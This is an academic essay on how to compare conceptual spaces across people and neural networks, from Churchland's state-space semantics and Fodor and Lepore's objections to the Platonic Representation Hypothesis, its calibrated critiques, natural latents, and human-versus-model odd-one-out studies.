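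It is also unclear what gives an axis its meaning. If a concept's content is its position relative to the axes, the axes can't get theirs the same way without a regress. Churchland could say that an axis stands for redness because red things cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore then ask why DOG couldn't be about dogs simply because dogs cause it, in which case its position in the space would be irrelevant.

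### Comparing distances instead of positions

Aarre Laakso, then in the philosophy department at Churchland's university, worked with Cottrell on an answer. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compare two networks without asking what any axis stands for:

1. Present the same stimuli to both networks and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between every two patterns. For *m* stimuli there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances.
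3. Put the distances in the same order for both networks and calculate the correlation between the two lists.

Suppose network A has one unit, whose activity is 0 for red, 1 for orange and 5 for blue. Network B has two units, whose activities are (0, 0) for red, (1.2, 1.6) for orange and (6, 8) for blue.

| Pair of stimuli | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 2 |
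| Orange and blue | 4 | 8 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 10 |

If *x* stands for the distances in A and *y* for those in B, with means x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Here the numerator and denominator are both 52/3, so r is exactly 1, the highest possible value. The networks have different numbers of units and share no axes, but in both, orange is four times as far from blue as from red.

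The correlation ignores differences of overall size, as well as any shift, rotation or reflection of the whole arrangement. Churchland's own measure doesn't ignore size. For each pair of stimuli, it divides the difference between the two distances by their sum, then subtracts the average of these fractions from 1. In this example every fraction is 1/3, so the similarity is only 2/3. How similar two spaces are therefore depends partly on which differences one chooses to ignore.

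Townsend explains that Churchland at first let each axis stand for a property, but from 1998 relied on the positions of points relative to each other. Churchland's *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?* compares a concept to a spot on a road map. The spot stands for a particular place because of its distances from everything else on the map. Its grid reference, say G-17, has nothing to do with what it stands for, because the printer could have turned all the roads by 45 degrees without changing those distances.

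### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tried their method on networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They had 627 patterns, each a record of how much light a sample reflected at various wavelengths. They reduced each pattern to twelve readings and presented it to the networks in one of four codes:

- In the "real" code, each reading was a number between 0 and 1.
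- In the "binary" code, each reading was a string of eight ones and zeros.
- In the "gaussian" code, five units shared each reading, and each unit was most active for readings near its own preferred value.
- In the "sequential" code, the network received only the sample's serial number, from 001 to 627.

Laakso and Cottrell thought of the codes as the sense organs of different species. Because the samples were sorted by colour, the serial numbers in the sequential code carried some information about it. For each code, they trained five networks from different random starting weights. They measured the distances in each network's middle layer, which had three units. With 627 patterns, each list had 196,251 distances, one for each pair of patterns.

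Among networks that used the same code, the correlations were all above 0.87. Between networks with different codes, they were above 0.8, or somewhat lower if one network used the sequential code. Laakso and Cottrell concluded that individuals with different senses can represent the world in similar ways.

The result is less surprising than the talk of species suggests, because three of the input codes were already alike. The real and gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. All the networks also learned the same five labels, which would push samples with the same label together in each network. But the networks weren't simply copying their inputs, since in a second experiment the distances in the middle layer had an average correlation of only 0.23 with those in the real code.

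In that experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of units in the middle layer. Networks with three to ten units had an average correlation of about 0.93 with others that used the same code, so the number of units made little difference. But the correlation between networks with the real code and networks with the sequential code was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because they trained the networks for less time than before. Even so, both groups had learned to sort the same samples under the same five labels, so learning the same categories doesn't guarantee a similar arrangement.

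### From similar activity to similar content

Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded. The axes in a network are units or neurons, but they had asked about axes that are properties a thinker attributes to things. In their view, Laakso and Cottrell had at best explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. They compared that problem to asking how tubes and transistors can both be amplifiers, which is a good question but has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

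They also doubted that the method would work for concepts. Suppose my space has axes only for hardness, colour and weight, and we agree about where rocks belong on all three. Your space also has an axis for being alive, and you think rocks are more alive than turtles. Our concepts of rocks hardly seem similar, although my whole space fits inside yours.

This example is a problem for Churchland's suggestion that one can compare two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger, but less of a problem for comparing distances. If you think rocks are that lively, your concept of them should be much closer to your concepts of animals than mine is to my concepts of animals, and the correlation between our lists will fall. In the Nebraska case, one extra belief would change the distances very little. So the method gives sensible answers where Fodor and Lepore said there were none. But someone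 must still decide which concepts to include, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice.

Townsend found a case of this. He repeated Laakso and Cottrell's experiments with consistent results, then trained networks on two sets of photographs to recognise the person in each picture. For networks with 5 to 25 units in the middle layer, the correlation over all the photographs averaged 0.83 on one set and 0.74 on the other. When he compared only the prototypes, one for each person, it was 0.07 on both. The networks probably all put photographs of the same person close together, which was enough for a high overall correlation, but differed almost at random in which people they put near each other. In networks with 80 units, the correlation between prototypes was about 0.8.

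Churchland replied to Fodor and Lepore that he was comparing arrangements of prototypes, not brain states. Two systems can have the same arrangement even if they differ in every connection and in how many neurons they have, and even if one of them isn't a brain. He also argued that the arrangement contains knowledge. When Cottrell's network received a photograph of a woman called Mary with a fifth of her face covered, it still identified her, and its middle layer represented her whole face, with eyes roughly like hers. Churchland took this to show that the network had learned what faces in general are like, and Mary's in particular.

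This is good evidence that the network uses information carried by positions in its space, but it doesn't show that every distance carries such information. Townsend's small networks recognised people accurately without agreeing on who resembled whom, so those distances can't have mattered much to the task. To treat a distance as part of a concept's content, one would have to show that changing it changes what the network does.

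### Matching without labels

The method also requires someone to say which patterns go together. If we swapped the labels for orange and blue in network B, its list of distances would become 10, 8, 2 instead of 2, 8, 10, and the correlation with network A would drop from 1 to about −0.85. Laakso and Cottrell paired the patterns by the colour samples that caused them. Neuroscientists who now compare brains in a similar way face the same limit. As Zinszer et al. (2016) point out, the comparison measures how well the patterns match overall but doesn't itself find which items correspond.

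Churchland conceded this, which was awkward because he wanted an account of meaning that relied only on what is inside a thinker. He answered that the labels are unnecessary. Suppose two networks each have four prototypes, which form the corners of an irregular solid. We can lay the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other and turn the first solid until all the corners meet. If the solids have the same shape, only one position works, and it pairs the prototypes without reference to what caused them. (Churchland also allowed one solid to be the mirror image of the other.) If the shapes are only roughly alike, we choose the position with the best fit.

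The psychologists Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program that does something like this. They placed points at random on a plane, copied them, moved each copy slightly, and gave the program only the distances within each set. At one level of disturbance, it paired every point with its copy in fewer than half of the trials with three points, 74% of those with five and 92% of those with fifteen. More points make the task easier because each point has a more distinctive set of distances to the others.

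They concluded that people need corresponding concepts, rather than identical or merely similar ones. John's concept ALLIGATOR is similar to Joan's concept CROCODILE, but the two don't correspond, because John has another concept that fits hers better. Correspondence is normally all or nothing, so it explains why we say two people have the same concept of mushrooms even if only one of them knows about spores. It also avoids Fodor's dilemma about shared beliefs, since the program compares distances without having to identify which beliefs the two people share.

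### A colour space that maps onto itself

Both procedures depend on the arrangement being irregular. Imagine creatures whose colour space is a perfect square, with red, yellow, green and blue at the corners in that order, each one unit from the centre. Neighbouring colours are about 1.41 units apart and opposite colours are 2 units apart. A quarter turn moves red to yellow's position, yellow to green's, green to blue's and blue to red's, and leaves every distance the same.

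If we pair the red of one such creature with the red of another, yellow with yellow, and so on, the correlation is 1. It is also 1 if we pair the first creature's red with the second's yellow, yellow with green, green with blue and blue with red. Of the 24 ways to pair four points with four others, eight give a correlation of 1. If content consists only of relations between points, nothing makes one corner of the square RED rather than YELLOW, even though each creature easily tells red things from yellow ones.

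Goldstone and Rogosky's program can handle partial symmetry. In one of their examples, two points had the same four distances to the other points, but the program told them apart by how those other points were related to each other. This doesn't help in the square, because the other corners are just as interchangeable.

Churchland accepted that such cases are possible but thought they didn't matter much. A network with many units and connections is extremely unlikely to arrange its prototypes symmetrically. Human colour space, for example, is lopsided, since the purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue. If a network did arrange its prototypes symmetrically, it would simply have more than one correct translation, like a drawing of a bearded man that shows the same face when turned upside down because the hair becomes the beard.

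This seems a fair answer about matching, but a unique match shows only which point in one system corresponds to which point in the other, not what either point is about. The distances 1, 4 and 5 in network A could also be the distances between three towns on a straight road. Goldstone and Rogosky themselves say that their program doesn't connect concepts to the world. The two patients in Burge's thought experiment are physically identical, so their spaces would match perfectly, but on Burge's view only one of them is thinking about arthritis.

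Churchland held that a whole set of concepts represents the part of the world whose structure it mirrors, as a map does. But a map of three towns along a road fits any road with three towns spaced the same way. We would normally identify the road by asking which one the mapmaker surveyed, but that relies on the kind of causal connection Churchland wanted to leave out of his account.

Allowing even a few such connections solves the problem of the square. If we know which corner red things activate and which corner yellow things activate, the distances determine the other two. Similarly, Goldstone and Rogosky found that giving their program one correct pair to start with improved its matching of the remaining points. Fodor and Lepore ask why causes shouldn't fix the content of every concept if they fix the content of some, and one answer is that relations can fix the content of the others.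 But content is then no longer purely relational, and the two creatures' concepts correspond only because the same colours, not merely similar ones, activate the corners we started from.

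## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same representations

Laakso and Cottrell compared small networks that had all learned the same five colour labels. Researchers now compare networks with billions of weights that different organisations have trained on different material, some only on text and others only on images. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such networks grow more alike as they improve and are converging on a single statistical model of reality.

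The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. According to the hypothesis, a photograph of a dog and a caption about it are like two shadows of the same event. A network trained on enough photographs and another trained on enough text should both learn the pattern of events behind their data, and so arrange the same items in the same way.

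Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks. Those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations, while the weak networks' representations varied more. They then gave image networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and measured how closely the two sets of representations matched. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to match the image networks more closely.

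"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained networks might arrive at the same representations. The more tasks a network must handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training seems to favour simple solutions, so large networks don't use their extra capacity to find odd ones.

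They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling items that occur close together from items that don't. At its best, such a network gives items *a* and *b* vectors whose product is

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c,

where P(a | b) is the probability of finding *a* near *b*, P(a) is the overall probability of *a*, and c is a constant. If leashes turn up eight times as often near dogs as they do in general, the first term is log 8. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and that either identifies the event completely. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for captions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

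Real pictures and captions each contain information the other lacks. No caption conveys everything about watching a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that missing information limits how closely the networks' representations can match. They found that longer captions made the match closer, as one would expect if short captions were part of the problem.

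### Two measures of agreement

Their main measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, one finds its *k* nearest neighbours in network A and its *k* nearest neighbours in network B, and counts how many are on both lists. For *n* items, the score is

s = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) is the set of item *i*'s neighbours in A. A score of 1 means that all the lists agree, and 0 means that no item has a neighbour in common.

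Suppose that an image network and a language model each place five items along a line:

| | Forest | Wolf | Dog | Cat | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | 0 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Language model | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

With *k* = 2, the wolf's neighbours are the dog and the cat in the image network, but the dog and the forest in the language model. The cat's neighbours are the dog and the wolf in the image network, but the dog and the sofa in the language model. Each of these two animals therefore has half its neighbours in common across the networks, and the other three items have the same neighbours in both. The overlap is (1 + ½ + 1 + ½ + 1)/5 = 0.8.

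Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of items, not just neighbours. One subtracts the average vector from all the vectors in each network and then multiplies the vectors pair by pair. This gives a table of similarities K for network A and another, L, for network B. CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is 0.93 for the five items. If the image network placed the sofa at 100 instead of 14, CKA would fall to 0.60, because it depends on how far apart the items are. The overlap would still be 0.8, because it depends only on which items are closest, and no item's two nearest neighbours would change.

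Huh and colleagues tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They preferred neighbour overlap because the exact similarity between, for example, an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is reasonable, but it makes the evidence weaker than the hypothesis requires, since networks with the same model of reality should also agree on that similarity. The best overlap between a language model and an image network was also low, at 0.16 with *k* = 10, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

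### Correcting for chance

Some of the agreement might be accidental. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike.

One is width, the number of entries in a network's vectors. Even if two networks have nothing to do with each other, their CKA isn't zero, and it grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries divided by the number of items. In the comparisons of language models with image networks, this ratio was as high as 8. Overlap is much less affected. If the networks are unrelated, each of an item's *k* neighbours in one has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being among its neighbours in the other. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, the expected overlap is 10/1,000, or 0.01, however wide the networks are. (For the five items above it is 2/4, so 0.8 is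 less impressive than it looks.)

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows beforehand which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores produced by chance will tend to be higher than the highest of 50.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by calibration. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, compare all the layers again and note the best score. They repeat this many times and take a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed at most about 5% of the time. If the real score is s and the highest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

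max[(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

They recalculated the scores for 204 pairs of a language model and an image network. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Comparisons of language models with video networks gave a similar result. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between items, even short ones. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things.

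The correlation was still 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues say they found little evidence of global convergence, not that they disproved it. The Platonic hypothesis implies their hypothesis, since networks that match on all distances also match on neighbours. But the match on neighbours now needed its own explanation, and other researchers soon asked how much of it there was.

### Larger test sets and stricter tests

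In a collection of 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only two cars, both networks will probably pick the second as a neighbour of the first, even if they represent cars very differently. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). With *k* = 10, the overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to 0.008 among 15 million. In the larger collection, the image network might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make of car.

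Chance overlap among 15 million items would be less than one in a million, so a score of 0.008 is still far above chance. But networks with the same representation would score highly however many items there were. Pairs of language models and pairs of image networks scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million items, so a large collection doesn't always eliminate agreement. The overlap between pictures and text also held steady when *k* was always 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image networks and language models divide the world into the same broad categories but organise the details differently.

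Missing details in the captions might explain why language and image networks agree less than two image networks do. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gains had mostly stopped by 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two image networks. They also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend, in which better models matched image networks more closely. As models' scores rose on tests of reasoning and knowledge, their agreement with image networks levelled off. On two older language tests, the trend partly continued. These results count against a simple prediction that better models will always match more closely, although the comparison used the same image networks throughout, and these may have limited agreement.

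In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) question the Aristotelian conclusion. They point out that overlap compares only nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA compares all the items and takes distances into account. To separate these two differences, they needed a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the example above, both networks have the same tree, which runs from forest to wolf to dog to cat to sofa, so all four links match even though the neighbours don't.

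Over 204 pairs of networks, agreement about trees rose with network size much as agreement about neighbours did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. then gave less credit for a shared link or neighbour the more the two networks disagreed about its length. At a tolerance of 0.01, where a mismatch of 1% removes about two thirds of the credit, only 5.8% of the agreement about neighbours and 5.5% of the agreement about trees remained. Any rule like this lowers scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which suggests that as networks grow, their agreement about which things belong together increases much more than their agreement about how far apart those things are.

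### Criteria of different strength

Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that these studies disagree largely because they apply different tests. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest test requires agreement on all distances between items. The next requires agreement on distances up to a common scale, as a perfect CKA does, and the one after that requires agreement only on the order of all distances, from the closest pair of items to the farthest. Agreement on neighbours and agreement on spanning trees are weaker still, and neither implies the other. The two networks in the example agree on the tree but not on all neighbours, and other pairs do the reverse. If combinations of tests also count as tests, the tests form a mathematical lattice.

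On this account, the Platonic hypothesis is a claim at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it comes from near the bottom. The other studies need some correction too. With a fixed number of neighbours, a larger collection tests agreement at shorter distances, so a falling score partly reflects a harder test. Shi and colleagues found the same fall, from a median of 0.091 among 256 images to 0.0085 among 16,384. This doesn't refute Koepke and colleagues, who had said that their test became finer as the collection grew, but a single overlap score is hard to interpret without the size of the collection.

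Shi and colleagues also argue that the spanning-tree measure mostly repeats nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of those that the networks shared. The networks usually shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grows with model size. The evidence that larger networks agree more about the *whole* arrangement is therefore weaker than the correlation of 0.968 suggests.

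They also found that calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 when shuffled captions score 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.55 when they score 0.45. After calibration, the small model scores 0.29 and the larger one 0.18. This can happen with CKA because its chance level rises with the number of directions in which a layer's vectors vary. It hardly happens with overlap, because its chance level is the same for every layer.

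Shi and colleagues measured the trend in four families of language models. They used the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA with an image network, averaged over the image networks. A value of 1 means that a larger model always scores higher.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
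| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The LLaMA-1 result does not show that larger models drift away from image networks, because the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that really matched best. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layers in advance, either the middle ones or the last, the trend in CKA kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

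This seems right, but their own results are also fragile. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would persist if they calibrated each pair of layers before picking the best, but it reversed to −0.88. The results also depended on trimming extreme activations before comparing networks, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without this step, the trend for the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The reversal in neighbour overlap is more worrying, since agreement about neighbours was the part of the evidence that had held up after calibration.

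Shi and colleagues tested whether two networks put all distances in the same order and differ only in how the scale is stretched. They looked for a rule that would convert one network's distances into the other's while keeping their order. Allowing the rule to be curved rather than straight removed only about a tenth of one percent of the mismatch, so the networks differ by more than a stretched scale.

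### Two runs of the same network

Even networks with the same design and data can end up with different representations. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The network from one training run can stretch the compressed vectors in some direction and undo the stretching in the reconstruction. Its output is then identical to that of a network from another run, but the distances between its compressed vectors are different. Neither more data nor better performance would steer training toward one representation over the other.

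In their experiment, none of 48 pairs of runs met the standard they had set for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any training set size. When they added a small penalty on large weights, a common practice in machine learning, the runs agreed reliably with about 4,000 or more training examples. In this case, convergence came from a detail of the training method, not from the world. This may not be true of large networks, which are far more complicated. Shi and colleagues also compared four pairs of Pythia language models trained from different random seeds. The neighbour overlap between paired runs hardly changed as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 items, so their agreement didn't fade at finer detail.

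### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical condition for when two minds ought to converge, which experiments like these can't establish. It imagines two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations by a hidden quantity, or latent, which the other might not use. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers, whatever his is.

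Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: once the latent Λ is known, X₁ tells one nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the temperature can be measured from any large region, and once it is known, knowing the details of one region doesn't help predict those of a distant one.

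The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent is then guaranteed to determine Alice's if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that it follows from either observation alone. If her latent is redundant, both observations carry the information in it. Whatever they have in common must pass through Bob's latent, so his latent contains that information too. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. The guarantee has to hold for either choice, so Alice's latent must follow from each observation alone. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

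A coin shows the difference between mediation and redundancy. Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches, because someone who knew it would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. But it isn't strictly redundant, since 1,000 tosses reveal it only to within about three percentage points. The median of a batch, which is heads if most tosses were heads, is nearly redundant. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the two medians differ only about 2% of the time. But the median doesn't mediate, because one should expect more heads in the second batch after 900 heads in the first than after 600, though the median is heads in both cases. The theory guarantees here that the bias nearly determines the median. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

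The theorem is sound, but its assumptions are strong. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe, and many situations have no natural latent. The theorem also doesn't show that a trained network will use a natural latent even when one exists. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that networks do converge in practice, but the later studies make that evidence look weaker.

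Still, the idea suggests why image networks and language models might agree on categories but not on details. A photograph and its caption usually both show that there is a dog, but only the photograph shows exactly how its legs are placed. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, since each network receives only photographs or only text. It also concerns whether one latent can be worked out from another, which can be possible even when the distances don't match, as in two runs of the autoencoder.

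### From convergence to content

If networks did converge, the cause might be the world they all learn about, but it might also be their data, since image networks and language models both get much of their training data from the internet. Huh and colleagues add that researchers may be steering their systems towards human-like representations, and that everyone builds for the same kinds of hardware. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are supposed to be converging to, and that measured agreement depends on the items compared as well as on the networks.

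Even if the same things in the world caused two networks' representations to match, that would not settle what the representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, show this with a problem from Fodor. Suppose a state in a network occurs when the input shows a dog, and also when it shows a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the network is sometimes wrong, or it might represent dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses, in which case the network is never wrong. A second network with a perfectly matching state would respond to the same pictures, so the match would not show which one the state represents.

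Landau and Keren take the work on calibration to show that Fodor's problem has practical consequences. That seems doubtful, because accidental similarity is a statistical problem that better measurement can remove, whereas Fodor's problem would remain even if every distance matched exactly. Their positive proposal is more useful. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, they tie a state's content to its function, so researchers should find out which parts of a network rely on the state and what goes wrong when it misfires. If both networks used their states to pick out dogs, and did worse at their tasks when horses activated those states, we would have a reason to say that both represent dogs.

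The lack of a close match doesn't show that two networks have different concepts either. The neighbours of DOG in a network reflect associations with things such as wolves, sofas and leashes, and in people these would belong to the conception rather than the concept. Burge's patient and his doctor would presumably arrange diseases differently, but they still share the concept of arthritis, which is why they can disagree about it.

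## How closely people and networks agree

A network may arrange animals or tools differently from a person, but two people may also arrange them differently. To judge whether a network differs from people in a way that matters, we first need to know how much people differ from each other.

### Agreement among people

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States about either ten animals or ten politicians. Each participant compared one target, such as a finch, with all 36 pairs of the other nine animals or politicians. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, they chose the one more similar to the target. They answered every question twice, each time guessing how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

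Participants repeated their own answers 88% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. Agreement between different people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% for different targets. If a share p of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. The 33% figure must therefore measure something other than simple agreement, so Marti and colleagues can't be quite right to conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

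Their main analysis, which doesn't depend on this figure, used a statistical model to group people by their answers. The model is biased toward a small number of groups, but it separates people whose answers differ from each other more than a single person's answers normally vary. The analysis produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. If each group has its own concept, the chance that two random people share a concept is between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

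Participants had little idea of this variation. On most questions they expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, whatever the true share was. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority. Participants' guesses rose reliably only on questions where more than about 80% of people agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. The model found similar numbers of groups, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

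The number of groups depends on the strict assumption that two people with the same concept agree as often as one person agrees with himself a few minutes later. If people remember their first answer when a question comes back, the 88% is too high, and the model may have separated people who differ only slightly. But Marti and colleagues asked about few items, and more questions might have revealed more differences. Their results are good evidence that people differ in stable ways, but weaker evidence about how many concepts there are.

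### Comparing definitions

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, let people describe things in their own words. They asked 125 participants to define a plant, a flower, a rose, clothing, a jacket, a blazer, a game, a board game and chess, each in 100 to 150 characters. A sentence encoder, which is a network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, turned each definition into 768 numbers. Durstewitz and Buehler then compared every pair of people's definitions of each thing. Their measure of how widely people share an understanding is roughly

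S = (1 + c̄)/2,

where c̄ is the average cosine between two people's definitions. S was lowest for plants, at 0.787, and highest for jackets, at 0.847.

These scores look high partly because even unrelated concepts score well above zero on this scale. The average cosine between one person's definition of a rose and another's definition of a jacket was 0.33, which would give a score of 0.665. The average cosine was 0.69 for two people's definitions of a rose and 0.60 for one person's definition of a rose and another's of a flower. By this measure, two people's definitions of a rose are only somewhat more alike than their definitions of a rose and a flower.

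To check that the vectors capture something about how people apply their concepts, Durstewitz and Buehler gave participants 18 choices between two descriptions. For "plant", participants chose whether a tall oak in a wild forest or a small ornamental orchid in a pot better matched their own understanding. Durstewitz and Buehler predicted that each person would choose the description whose vector was closer to the vector of their own definition. The prediction was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The ceiling was 89.3%, which is how often participants gave the same answer when a question was repeated.

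Much of this success did not depend on whose definition was used. Predictions from another participant's definition were right 60.6% of the time, so using a person's own definition added only 2.4 percentage points. Durstewitz and Buehler acknowledge that some of the questions were lopsided. On one about clothing, 114 of 115 people chose the same description. Their counts imply that always guessing the more popular description would have been right about 72% of the time, more often than the predictions based on definitions.

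They also found that some people's definitions were far from everyone else's, and that such differences between individuals accounted for 65% to 73% of the variation in distance between pairs. They take this as support for the idea that people have stable personal understandings. But each person defined each thing only once, so an oddly worded definition would have had the same effect as an unusual understanding. About four fifths of the participants were not native English speakers, although all were highly proficient.

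### Different conceptions or different concepts?

None of this shows that people have different concepts in the sense that matters for contradiction. Durstewitz and Buehler assume that a word such as "rose" expresses the same concept for all their participants, and measure how people's conceptions differ. Marti and colleagues speak of different concepts, but two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful are presumably disagreeing about seals, which suggests that they share the concept SEAL.

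Judgements of similarity are even harder to interpret. A penguin is like a chicken in its anatomy and like a seal in its habits, so two people with the same beliefs about penguins could give different answers if one was thinking of anatomy and the other of habits.

Holists would reply that people with different beliefs have different concepts. Statistics about beliefs and similarity can't settle that dispute. Other evidence would bear on it, such as whether two people pick out the same animals as seals, whether they would accept the same experts' corrections, and whether they come to agree when they learn the same facts, as Burge's patient and his doctor did.

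Marti and colleagues mention an 1893 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meanings of words rather than botany. Facts alone would not have settled the dispute, since a botanist and a grocer could agree on everything about how tomatoes grow and how people eat them, and still give different answers about whether a tomato is a fruit. If each accepts that the other is right in his own sense of the word, they probably have two concepts. But if they keep arguing about what a fruit *really* is, they may share one, at least on the Schroeters' view that people can share a concept while disagreeing about what it applies to.

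A network with an unusual conception of seals may therefore differ from the average person no more than many people do, but that doesn't settle whether it has the concept SEAL.

### Which one is the odd one out?

Most of the large comparisons between people and networks use the odd-one-out task, in which a person or a model is given three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares 4.7 million such choices from each of two models with a similar number from 12,340 people, using 1,854 objects. The people and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs. OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't process images, so it received names and short definitions.

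Du and colleagues then described each object with 66 numbers, fitted separately for people and for each model to predict their choices as well as possible. Many of the resulting dimensions are easy to name, such as how much an object has to do with animals or food.

| | Choices the 66 dimensions predicted | Best possible, given inconsistent choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 63.4% | 73.8% |
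| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |

These figures measure how well each system's choices fit its own dimensions, so they show that the choices are orderly, not that they are human-like. Measuring agreement with people requires comparing each system's dimensions with human ones. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 correlated above 0.4 with a human one, as did 31 of ChatGPT's.

Only people had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, while the models divided some familiar categories more finely, for example into livestock and wild animals. In one case, people chose by the colour red, while ChatGPT chose by whether the objects were protective. These differences arose partly because the test gave ChatGPT only definitions, which often leave out an object's colour. Descriptions of the particular photographs brought a language model's choices closer to people's. But Gemini saw the photographs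 and still had no dimensions for specific colours.

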